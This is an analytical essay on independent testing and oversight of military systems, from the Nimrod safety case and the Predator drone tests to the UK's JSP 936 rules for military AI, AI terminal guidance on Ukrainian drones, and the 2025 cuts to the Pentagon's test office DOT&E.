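QinetiQ neither built nor flew the Nimrod, so on paper it was independent. Independent checks are valuable because two people are less likely than one to miss the same hazard. Suppose each of three reviewers, working alone, would overlook a serious hazard one time in five. The chance that all three overlook it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the second and third sign because the first did, the chance is still 20%, and the extra signatures increase confidence without making the review more reliable.

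The ministry was QinetiQ's customer and wanted the job finished. Objecting would have meant more work, more cost and an awkward meeting, while approving had no immediate downside. These incentives don't fully explain QinetiQ's conduct, since it could have read the reports and raised its concerns politely. But nobody had told the company exactly what to check, and the project team was unlikely to ask how thoroughly it had checked. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in safety audits generally. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

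An evaluator who does object may lack the standing to make anyone listen. In 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety reviewed the Nimrod fleet and warned that shrinking resources and rising demands threatened safety. It called for highly attentive management, but officials dismissed its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Inspectorate later disappeared in the reorganisations, along with full airworthiness audits and the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF. Although the team belonged to the service that flew the aircraft, its warning was far more useful than the outside company's.

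Haddon-Cave's own inquiry did not look especially independent either. Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it had no statutory powers, worked in ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff, but he thought its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. The Review criticised ten people by name, and The Independent counted five from the ministry, including two four-star officers. Haddon-Cave had two years and the Defence Secretary's backing, and his report would go before Parliament. His task was also easier than QinetiQ's in one respect, because after 14 deaths nobody could tell him that the aircraft was safe anyway.

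### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. Independence would come from a regulator that could set rules, audit and enforce. In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that day, welcomed plans for an independent airworthiness authority under a three-star officer and a new system of "duty holders" who would answer for risks to life.

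The resulting Military Aviation Authority regulates every aircraft on the UK military register, including remotely piloted ones. Its powers come from a charter that the Defence Secretary grants to its parent body, the Defence Safety Authority. It is therefore separate from the squadrons and project teams, but not from the ministry that buys and uses the aircraft. Its manual makes the operator mainly responsible for identifying and managing risks. This corrects the Nimrod arrangement, in which the manufacturer assessed the risks and the operators never saw the assessment.

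In 2013 Haddon-Cave praised the authority for its remarkably fast progress. But the authority's own audits found that people in the organisations it regulates often understood safety cases poorly, especially when buying a new aircraft. Many safety cases contained evidence but no argument connecting it, and the equipment teams often still led the work. The authority commissioned outside research, which recommended in 2016 that it review safety cases at important stages of a programme and before an aircraft joins the register.

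A safety case written after the design is complete can do little except reveal problems that are expensive to fix. The military may then have to restrict how it uses the aircraft. Or the result may be what Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, called the "apologetic safety case", whose writers admit that something doesn't quite work and then explain why that is acceptable.

The authority publishes such findings, which is a good sign that the people it regulates have not captured it. It is harder to tell whether it has made flying safer, because catastrophic accidents are so rare that a decade without one would prove little, just as the Nimrod's 30 years of service proved little.

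Some old habits survived outside aviation. BAE Systems (2018) told a coroner that the ministry had not asked it to review the original design for its safety case reports on a tank in 2010 and the tank's gun in 2014. Both reports relied on users' experience and assumed that crews would follow their training and procedures. An assessor with such a narrow brief could do everything the customer asked and still miss a design flaw.

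### Britain's rules for military AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, from personnel software to weapons. AI that affects the safety of a larger system must also appear in that system's safety case. An AI-controlled drone on the military register therefore needs a safety case that covers its software.

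JSP 936 gives the main judgement to "risk owners", the people responsible for the risk of using a system. They must decide throughout the system's life whether the evidence justifies relying on it. A project team rates the system's ethical risk, which includes the risk of unreliable behaviour, by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. The rating determines who must approve the project.

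| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation responsible, such as one of the armed services, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

The ministry's AI policy unit must see any project whose AI produces "kinetic effects", which includes firing weapons, if the project's risk calls for a decision at the top of the department. But Britain's JSP 936 has no equivalent of the American rule that sends certain autonomous weapons to a panel of senior officials whatever their risk rating.

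The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. This sensibly avoids sending well-controlled projects to ministers, but wrongly assuming a safeguard exists can also lower the level of approval a project needs. If a team had rated the Nimrod this way and counted on the fire-suppression system, it would have reported a lower risk and might have made the decision itself. For an AI weapon, the safeguard might be an operator who is supposed to catch every wrong target, as with the Patriot crew that had about a minute to recognise a British Tornado.

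Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have proper assurance. When a system passes from its developers to the forces that will use it, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. The organisation's board must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported in 2025 that every major organisation had appointed its officer. Unlike QinetiQ's staff, these officers have a clear duty to ask questions, but they work for the organisations whose systems they oversee.

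The requirements for outside scrutiny are weaker. Under JSP 936, large projects and those with significant ethical risk "should" have an independent ethics assurance mechanism, which means it is recommended but not compulsory. The ethics manager on such a project can hold another job in the same organisation if competent and sufficiently independent. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and final verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. That team can belong to the same organisation as the developers.

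Other provisions address failures in the Nimrod case. Users must take part in testing, including after developers retrain a model, so a team could not repeat BAE's exclusion of the crews. Suppliers must show that they are competent to produce the system and the evidence for it. If the ministry's staff lack the expertise to judge that evidence, they must bring in outside help and learn from it. Anyone who finds an operational system behaving outside acceptable limits must take it out of use until someone with the right level of authority has reviewed it.

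JSP 936 also allows assessors to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. This comparison can be fair, and rejecting a better system because it is imperfect could lead to deaths. But the comparison requires a sound estimate of the old system's risks, and the Nimrod's owners had badly misjudged the risks of an aircraft they had flown for three decades.

The ministry described the 2024 rules as an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. It had not yet defined the skills required for any AI-specific job. Teams that can't meet a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), officials asked the panel for advice on applying the rules, not for comments on their text. The second part of JSP 936 contains the toolkit for assessing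 ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, lists it as unavailable to the public. Outsiders can therefore see who must approve an AI weapon at each level of risk, but not how the ministry decides which level applies.

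## Drones judged by their users in combat, from Predator to Ukraine

QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case too readily, but a tester can also reject a weapon that troops badly want. In September 2001 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that the Predator drone was neither operationally effective nor suitable. Within weeks American commanders were using it over Afghanistan and asking for more. Ukraine has since relied on users even more heavily. Its crews try new drones in combat and tell the makers what went wrong. The case for letting operators judge a weapon is stronger for drones than for the torpedo or the Patriot, though operators know far more about whether a drone reached its target than about whether it was the right target.

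### The test in Nevada

General Atomics developed the Predator under a 1994 programme for trying out new technology quickly. A pilot flew the aircraft from the ground, and it could send back live video for more than 20 hours. The Air Force deployed it overseas almost continuously from 1996 but did not run a full operational test until October 2000. According to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), the Air Force had by then received or ordered all 12 systems it planned to buy, each with four aircraft, so a bad result could no longer prevent the purchase.

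The Air Force's requirements, approved in 1997, called for Predators to watch an area up to 400 nautical miles from base 75% of the time, not counting bad weather. This requires a second aircraft to arrive before the first one leaves.

The Air Force's own test agency, AFOTEC, ran the test at a base in Nevada. It collected reliability data from several months of training flights, then flew two missions to try out jobs such as supporting air strikes and finding lost aircrew. Finally, 58 people with four aircraft tried to keep watch around the clock for a week. Bad weather grounded them three times and they lost the range for another 24 hours, so they flew only about half as much as planned. They also had to fly without the de-icing wings because the programme office had found a safety problem. Nobody asked for the opinions of the aircrews and planners who would use the pictures. The test was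 also too easy in one way, because the crews routinely trained over the same ground.

| What the Air Force required or expected | What the test showed |
|---|---|
| Coverage for 75% of the time at 400 nautical miles | An estimated 60%, using a handover procedure that the Air Force devised for the test and restricted soon afterwards |
| Accurate target locations | Errors about twice the permitted size at distances over 10,000 feet |
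| Flights of at least 20 hours | A need for preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average |
| Working connections to other military systems | Certification for three of seven critical connections |

The Predator also could not operate in rain or other mildly bad weather, and its cameras performed poorly at night from the required distance of 30,000 feet.

AFOTEC judged from the same results that the Predator was effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties". As with the Sergeant York gun, the evaluators agreed about the faults but not about how much they mattered. DOT&E thought the faults seriously hindered the missions in the Air Force's own requirements.

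### The Air Force's answer

Reporters already had the summary of DOT&E's findings when unnamed officials gave the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* on 31 October 2001. An Air Force official said the testers had used an old version of the aircraft, and that most of the fleet had since received better engines and sensors. He also said that the Air Force had built the Predator before writing the requirements, and that regional commanders were "begging for more Predators".

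The first argument conflicts with DOT&E's account, which says AFOTEC tested the sixth Predator system, the first with all the improvements the Air Force had specified for the production version. Later upgrades may still have helped, but the official gave few details. Asked how far off the Predator's target locations had been, he would say only that the error was no longer "hundreds of meters".

He was right that the requirements came after the design, but his argument is a better criticism of the requirements than of the test. The Air Force had written them itself three years before the test, and could have lowered them if 75% coverage was more than commanders needed.

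The commanders' enthusiasm is harder to dismiss. Before the Predator, they often had to rely on satellite and spy-plane photographs that were days old. They had also helped to find a way around one of the drone's worst faults. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) describes how the Predator could not give good enough coordinates for bombing during the 1999 Kosovo war, so the Air Force added a laser designator in three weeks. A laser-guided bomb follows the reflection of the beam and doesn't need coordinates, so the location error that DOT&E had correctly measured no longer mattered for laser-guided strikes. The war ended before anyone could use the designator in an attack, but the Air Force decided to fit one to every Predator it bought from fiscal year 2002.

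### Two different questions

In Afghanistan the Predator sent live video directly to AC-130 gunships, whose crews could study a target before they arrived and open fire without circling first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) quotes an Air Force general who had read DOT&E's report and thought, "That's very interesting, because it's working well with us."

At least three Predators had crashed in the campaign by then, two because ice formed on their wings in cloud. The testers had warned about this weakness.

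DOT&E had already explained how the Predator could fail a test and still seem to succeed in the field. Commanders gave it jobs within its known limits, and crews invented workarounds, some of them cumbersome. One, according to AccessWDUN, was to keep the aircraft on the ground unless the weather was perfect. DOT&E found that the Predator could not carry out the missions in the requirements document, but commanders compared having it with going without and found they were better off with it, since someone who would otherwise have no live video will be glad of a drone that provides it 60% of the time.

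The testers were not wrong, but their overall verdict was a poor guide for a commander deciding whether to use the Predator next week. Their detailed findings were much more useful, because they showed when to keep it on the ground. The office's new director wrote in the same annual report that he wanted to tell decision-makers what a system had demonstrated so far, instead of only passing or failing it against a set of requirements.

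Commanders could also tolerate crashes because they killed nobody on board. By October 2001 the Air Force had lost 19 of about 68 Predators, or 28%. The official at the briefing blamed many of the losses on landings, which are difficult for a pilot who sees only through a nose camera, but another official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that most had occurred over enemy territory. No air force would accept such losses in a crewed fleet, but a Predator cost about $2.5 million, and commanders thought the video was worth it.

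The Predator's loss rate fell with use. The Strategist's *Mayday* counts 105 Predators destroyed between 1997 and 2015, but by the late 2000s the rate had fallen to three or four per 100,000 flight hours, or one loss in roughly 1,250 to 1,700 flights of 20 hours each. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* credits better pilot training and changes to the aircraft. This is good evidence for learning by fielding, since no test programme would have flown hundreds of thousands of hours. Aircraft losses are also easy failures to learn from, because an air force always notices them.

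### The Predator that nobody independent had tested

DOT&E evaluated the Predator as a reconnaissance drone. In 2001 the Air Force was also testing it with Hellfire missiles, in a project it called experimental, but it gave DOT&E none of the results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 12 of the 16 missiles hit the old tanks they were aimed at. Three landed just behind the tanks because some of the laser light had reflected off the ground there, and one missed by miles.

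The hit rate was 75%, but with only 16 shots the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 93%. None of the targets was moving, because the Air Force ran out of money before the moving-target phase. The Central Intelligence Agency then used armed Predators in Afghanistan. The commanders' praise for the Predator's video is therefore little evidence of whether the aircraft was reliable enough to kill with, and DOT&E had no data on that question either.

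The Air Force fielded the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, in much the same way. Air Combat Command ordered it into early service in 2007, and DOT&E recorded that it went to the war zone without dedicated operational testing. The Reaper was tested afterwards, and DOT&E's *MQ-9 Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* found it suitable and effective in its "killer" role. The Air Force had taken a risk, because it could not have known this result when it sent the Reaper to war.

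### How AI terminal guidance works

Ukraine's most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge. The pilot watches video from its camera and steers it into the target. A jammer can drown out the radio link with noise. Jamming is strongest close to the jammer, which is often near whatever it protects. A low-flying drone may also lose its signal behind trees or buildings. In both cases, the pilot tends to lose control in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

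AI terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. In the simplest version, which CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls pixel lock, it works as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target and marks it on the screen.
2. A small computer on the drone stores what the target looks like and searches each new camera frame for the closest match.
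3. It measures how far the match is from the middle of the picture and steers to bring it back there.
4. It repeats this many times a second until impact.

The camera and computer are on board, so the drone can follow a moving target and finish the attack without radio or satellite navigation. If the drone covers the last 500 metres in ten seconds, a truck moving at 64 kilometres an hour travels almost 180 metres in that time, and an attack on its original position would miss.

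More advanced software recognises types of target and suggests them to the pilot. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that can detect tanks, artillery, infantry and civilian cars, among other things. According to CSIS, it locks on from a kilometre away and strikes to within about 90 centimetres. Recognition at that distance is difficult because the target looks so small. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the picture covers a width of two kilometres at that range, and a seven-metre vehicle fills only about seven pixels. With a 30-degree lens, the vehicle fills about 25 pixels, as would an inflatable decoy or a civilian lorry of the same length.

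A tracker can also switch from one object to another. The Air Force official at the 2001 briefing said this could happen with the armed Predator, whose camera might lose a moving vehicle as it passed something of similar colour and brightness. A human pilot would probably notice the mistake, but can't see or correct it when the link to the drone is jammed.

A drone is an autonomous weapon if it can find another target after losing the one its pilot marked, but not if it only pursues the marked object, because then a person chose the target. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Ukrainian forces still left the decision to attack to people, but ZIR was working on a drone that could search a specified area and attack what it found. Varenikova (2026) reported that by June of that year some Ukrainian systems could single out enemy soldiers.

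### What the hit rates show

The best-known figures come from a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. CSIS reports that AI guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that a crew then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The second claim roughly follows from the first, so it adds little independent support. The average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate, which is about seven at 15% and 1.3 at 75%.

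How much AI guidance improves the hit rate depends heavily on the starting rate. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If this is the right comparison, AI guidance makes a hit about one and a half to two and a half times as likely. CSIS's lower starting figures imply a fivefold increase at the middle of the range, although CSIS itself describes the gain as three to four times.

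The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than at an exact point on it. A strike that close may destroy a van but leave a tank working. AI-guided drones were also scarce when CSIS collected its figures. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, when it built almost two million drones. If the army gave them to its best crews or used them on its easiest targets, some of the improvement came from the crews or the targets rather than the software. A fair trial would have randomly assigned drones with and without AI guidance to the same crews.

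The guidance still clearly helps. It removes a specific cause of failure, and people who risk their lives on these missions keep asking for it. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot on a 20-kilometre strike against what appeared to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%.

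*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described the technology as widespread by July 2026. It had spread from short-range FPVs to fixed-wing drones that attacked supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

### From the front line to the factory

Ukraine approves AI guidance partly as a component, separately from the drone that carries it. CSIS reports that the military assigns each module an official code in line with NATO standards and formally accepts it into service. Forces can then buy the module in bulk and fit it to different drones. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine had more than 500 drone makers by 2025, so approving every combination of module and drone separately would take much longer.

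But a module that works on one drone may not work on another, because the weight, wiring and camera position differ. CSIS says fitting ZIR's module to a new drone takes several weeks to a month of manual adjustment. An approval for the module therefore doesn't cover the whole weapon unless someone also tests the module on that drone.

Feedback makes the Ukrainian system quick. ZIR continuously collects complaints from new pilots and works with drone schools, which can teach the basics in a day. Ukrainian companies train small AI models on small sets of images, so they can retrain them soon after the enemy changes camouflage. The Ministry of Defence selects useful images from its collection and lets companies train models on them in a protected environment. Software at the front might be updated twice before a conventional test centre finished planning its tests.

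Users also have no reason to flatter the product. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months in a Ukrainian drone team, wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that one of his main complaints was how easily jamming defeated the drones. A year later, Axe thought AI guidance had largely solved that problem. Jajcay's criticism was fair when he made it, but in this war even a good evaluation can go out of date within months.

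The American company Skydio learned about jamming in the same way. It told CSIS that its X2 reconnaissance drone used fixed radio frequencies because the US military's requirements dated from the early 2010s, when US opponents did little jamming. Russian forces jammed the X2 in 2022, which hurt Skydio's reputation in Ukraine. The company says it had warned of this. Its staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times in two years and used what they learned in a new model, the X10D, which can resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation. Skydio has since sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

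This account comes from Skydio and ends well for the company, but Skydio had little reason to invent its drone's embarrassing failure. Like the Sergeant York gun, the X2 faced a threat that its customer's specification had left out. A test office that relied on the same requirements might have approved the drone, while Ukrainian crews could discover the problem by switching it on near a Russian jammer.

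### What crews cannot see

Crews are good at finding faults like the X2's because they are common and obvious. Suppose a brigade launches 1,000 AI-guided drones in a month. If a fault spoils one flight in five, the crews will see it about 200 times and complain within days. If it spoils one flight in 1,000, they will see it about once. Even with a 75% hit rate, they will have about 250 misses, most of them caused by jamming, weather or bad luck, and nothing distinguishes the one caused by faulty software.

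An army that pools its users' results could judge a drone's reliability better than any one user can. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Ukraine produced close to three million FPV drones in 2025, or about 3,000 every nine hours. No test range can run trials on that scale. But a combat flight counts as a trial only if someone finds out what happened and records it, which the US Army failed to do for most of its Patriot engagements.

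AI guidance makes it harder for pilots to judge how well a drone worked. With an ordinary FPV drone, the pilot usually sees the target until the moment of impact. A drone with terminal guidance may fly its last few hundred metres after the video has cut out. The guidance is most valuable when the link fails, which is also when the pilot has the least evidence of what the drone hit. A second drone can film the attack from above if it arrives in time.

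The gap is much worse for civilians. If 750 of 1,000 attacks on vehicles along a supply road hit something, and 15 of those hits were on civilian vans that the software had mistaken for military ones, the recorded hit rate would still be 75%. The victims' families would be on the enemy's side of the front and would not know which company to complain to. Retraining the software on these records could even reinforce the mistake, because the hits on the vans would be recorded as successes.

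Good video doesn't solve this problem if the operator doesn't care. The Institute for the Study of War points out that FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit, yet Russian pilots have struck obvious civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The attacks were deliberate, not failures of guidance, but they show that a drone can fully satisfy its users while killing people it should never have been aimed at.

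Some failures also kill the people who could report them. If a charge explodes and kills the crew arming it, their unit may blame enemy fire. A unit that gives up on a drone may stop sending reports, and the maker will then hear mostly from satisfied customers.

### When war justifies fielding first

Testing takes time, and in a war people die while they wait for a weapon. A simple model shows when the wait is worth it. Suppose a drone saves b lives a month, but has a fault that costs f lives a month and that only a proper test would reveal. The test takes T months, and the drone then stays useful for another L months. Fielding it at once and never testing it saves (b − f) × (T + L) lives. Testing it first, and fixing the fault, saves b × L. Fielding at once is therefore better if:

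b × T > f × (T + L)

If the drone would save ten lives a month, waiting six months for a test loses 60 lives. If it would stay in service for two years after the test, fielding it at once is better only if the fault leads to fewer than two deaths a month. If the enemy will make it obsolete three months after the test, the limit rises to almost seven. The case for fielding before testing is therefore strongest for weapons that save many lives now and will soon be obsolete, which describes a Ukrainian FPV better than a torpedo or an aircraft.

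The model leaves out the better choice of fielding the drone and testing it at the same time. This saves (b − f) × T lives during the test and b × L afterwards. It beats testing first whenever the drone does more good than harm, and it always beats never testing. Even when war justifies using a weapon before the test is complete, it rarely justifies cancelling the test.

But nobody knows f before the test, and a count of lives doesn't show whose they are. The b lives are mostly those of the force's own soldiers, whose commanders can accept risks on their behalf. If the fault makes the drone attack civilian vans, the f lives are those of people who had no say, and nobody will be able to tell from the crews' reports how many there are. Some evidence on that particular fault should come before the first attack, even in an emergency.

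Testing need not take six months. A test team could put tanks and civilian vehicles on a range, lock a drone without a warhead on to a tank, jam the link and drive a van across the drone's path. Sixty runs without a switch to the van would show that the chance of a switch was probably no more than about 5% per run under those conditions. That is not a low error rate, but a tracker that regularly jumps to the wrong vehicle would almost certainly fail the test. Engineers already need several weeks to fit a module like ZIR's to a new drone, so the team could do much of this work before the first drone was ready for the front.

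## The Pentagon's independent test office and the cuts of 2025

A military that fields weapons before it has finished testing them needs testers who can keep up. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of about three quarters in the civilian staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that had rejected the Sergeant York gun and the Predator drone. Congress had written the office's independence into law in 1983, and most of that law remained in force after the cuts, but it did not set a staffing level.

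### How Congress made the office independent

The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The armed services still run the operational tests of their own weapons, but DOT&E can send observers.

Section 139 of Title 10, which PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces with its amendments, establishes the director's position. The president appoints a civilian, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can take a concern directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and the officials who buy weapons have no authority over the director or the staff. The director can see any department records or data that the job requires.

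Each January the director must send a report to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, so the Secretary can't soften it first. The services may comment on a draft, but the director can issue the report without their comments if they take too long.

The office relies on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for much of its analysis. IDA is a government-funded non-profit research centre that also manages the department's raw test data. Section 4171, the law on testing major programmes, also protects the independence of such advisers. According to PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, the director may not hire anyone to advise on a system if they have helped a service or contractor develop, produce or test it. The director can waive this rule in writing, but the department's inspector general reviews every waiver.

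### What the director can block

The director has far more freedom to criticise a weapon than power to stop it.

| Decision | Director's power over a major programme |
|---|---|
| How many weapons to buy for operational testing | Decides |
| Starting the operational test | Can block it by refusing to approve the plan or its funding |
| Buying early batches at a low rate | None |
| Sending the weapon to war before testing ends | None, but must report to Congress as soon as practicable |
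| Moving to full production | Must report first, but an unfavourable report doesn't block it |
| Declaring a unit ready for combat | None |

A programme counts as major if it meets the general legal definition, which depends mainly on cost, or if the director designates it. The director can therefore bring a cheap weapon under the same rules. This could be important for AI, because targeting software that determines who is killed may cost far less than a ship.

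The director's strongest power is control over the test plan, because it can change what the test reveals. Once the test is over, the director can only describe the results and hope that someone with more authority acts on them.

### The F-35B on USS Wasp

In May 2015 the US Marine Corps spent less than two weeks flying six F-35Bs, the version of the F-35 fighter that can land vertically, from the assault ship USS Wasp. It called the trial Operational Test One. After the trial and an inspection of the squadron, it declared its first F-35Bs ready for combat on 31 July.

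Nine days earlier, DOT&E's director, Michael Gilmore, had written in an internal memo that the trial was not an operational test in any sense and could not have shown the aircraft to be ready even for limited combat. Some equipment the jets would need in a fight was missing or not yet cleared for use. Most of the other aircraft that would normally crowd the ship's deck had stayed ashore. Contractors helped with repairs more than they probably would in a war. Even so, the Marines struggled to keep more than two or three of the six jets flyable on any given day.

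The Marine Corps had wanted to learn how the F-35B worked at sea, including how to move, refuel and repair it on a ship, and the trial helped it do so. The Marine Corps was also entitled to make the declaration, because Section 4171 does not require the director's consent. A service can reasonably accept an immature aircraft so that its crews can start learning to use it. But by calling the trial an operational test, the Marine Corps made its decision to accept the risk look like a finding about the aircraft.

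The declaration stood, and Gilmore's memo became public that September through a freedom of information request. Three years later, a Marine F-35B carried out the first American F-35 combat strike, in Afghanistan. It had newer software than the jets on the Wasp, so Gilmore's judgement of the 2015 version was never tested in combat.

The formal operational test of the F-35 began only in December 2018, after that strike. The testers needed a new simulator because they could not reproduce dense enemy defences in open air. DOT&E's director signed the final report in early 2024, more than eight years after the Marine Corps's declaration. When the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered almost 1,000 F-35s under what was officially low-rate production. The rule that full production must wait for the director's report had done little to limit how many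 aircraft the services bought before seeing that report.

### The case against the office

Weapon programmes often blame testing for their delays, according to a December 2025 GAO audit of the Pentagon's testing policy. Earlier that year, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019.

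A tester who finds a cracked wing does not cause the delay, because the wing needed repair anyway. But a crack is much cheaper to fix in the second year than in the tenth, and the American system tends to find faults late. Congress allows the director only to advise on developmental testing. This means the director does not have to judge a design that the office helped to shape, but it also makes it easier for a programme to leave the office out until the design is nearly finished.

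The December audit supports this criticism. It found that the policies for two acquisition routes, which account for most of the Pentagon's spending on weapons, largely left out good practices such as involving testers early. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of them by 12 August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

Frequent software updates make the problem worse. If engineers update a drone's targeting model every week, a test that takes six months to plan and run will describe a version that is 26 updates old. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. Its proposals include detailed simulations, AI-assisted testing and automatic checks during development, along with continued independent oversight. Jones (2025), in *After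 DOT&E*, sees the cuts as a turning point that invites new thinking about how to combine speed with confidence in a weapon.

The office accepts much of this criticism. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E promised to overhaul its policies and use data from a programme's whole life, including contractors' tests and early versions already in service. It also wants to build diagnostic tools into software to keep collecting data after fielding.

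These reforms would probably need a larger number of skilled testers, at least at first. Testers have to work out what is missing from a contractor's data, and one who joins a programme in its second year has to follow it for longer than one who joins in its tenth. The critics make a good case for changing how the office works, but a much weaker one for cutting most of its staff.

### The memo of 27 May

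Hegseth announced the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

The memo limited the office to 30 civilians, no more than one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. Within seven days, civilians who lost their posts were to receive notice and contractors had to stop work. The office's senior executives went on leave at once. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in temporary charge. Quade knew the work, but came from one of the services whose tests the office checks.

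The cut to 30 civilian staff was a reduction of 63% to 76%, depending on the starting figure. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, which gives 76%. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of those posts were filled, which gives 72%. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official who gave a starting figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff, which gives a 63% cut in civilians.

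Salaries can account for only a small part of the promised $300 million saving. Even if each of the 96 abolished posts cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save $24 million, so more than 90% of the saving would have to come from contractors and other spending. The Pentagon did not publish a breakdown. Senator Warren's office says that by May 2026 the department had given Congress no justification for the cuts. The department had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

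### What the auditors found

The cuts left the remaining staff with too much to do, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, an audit published on 30 June 2026. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, work in fields they did not know, or both. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. An officer without that background might accept a drone test with no jamming, or with the wrong kind.

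The office also oversaw fewer weapons. GAO gives the number of programmes on its oversight list for each fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Programmes on the list |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 237 |
| 2022 | 243 |
| 2023 | 266 |
| 2024 | 265 |
| 2025 | 173 |

The staff cuts do not explain all of the 35% fall in the number of programmes on the oversight list in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. But the list shrank much less than the staff did, so the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two in 2024 to almost six after the cuts.

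The office seems to have regained some posts since the cuts. GAO's breakdown by subject area adds up to 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The breakdown may leave out some kinds of post, because it adds up to 89 for May 2025 rather than 126. If the total of 45 is right, there were still nearly four programmes for each post.

When the contractors stopped work, the staff also lost access for about two months to the test data that IDA managed. The director still had a legal right to see the data, but the people who ran the archive were no longer under contract. Action officers also had fewer secure rooms for work on classified programmes.

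The loss of senior staff may also have weakened the office's influence with the military leaders of weapon programmes. The auditors found that its senior civilians had put it "on more equal standing" with those leaders. During the Second World War, captains' complaints about the Mark 14 torpedo had no effect until an admiral took up their case. A mid-level civilian who tells a general that a test is inadequate may have the same difficulty.

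The office did not oversee many newer weapons. The Pentagon uses a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition to develop prototypes and field weapons without many of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services could use such routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

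GAO reported that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught, but it reported a higher risk of this happening. It based that finding largely on interviews with the remaining staff, who had seen most of their colleagues lose their jobs and may have resented the cuts. Still, the figures on posts and programmes support their account.

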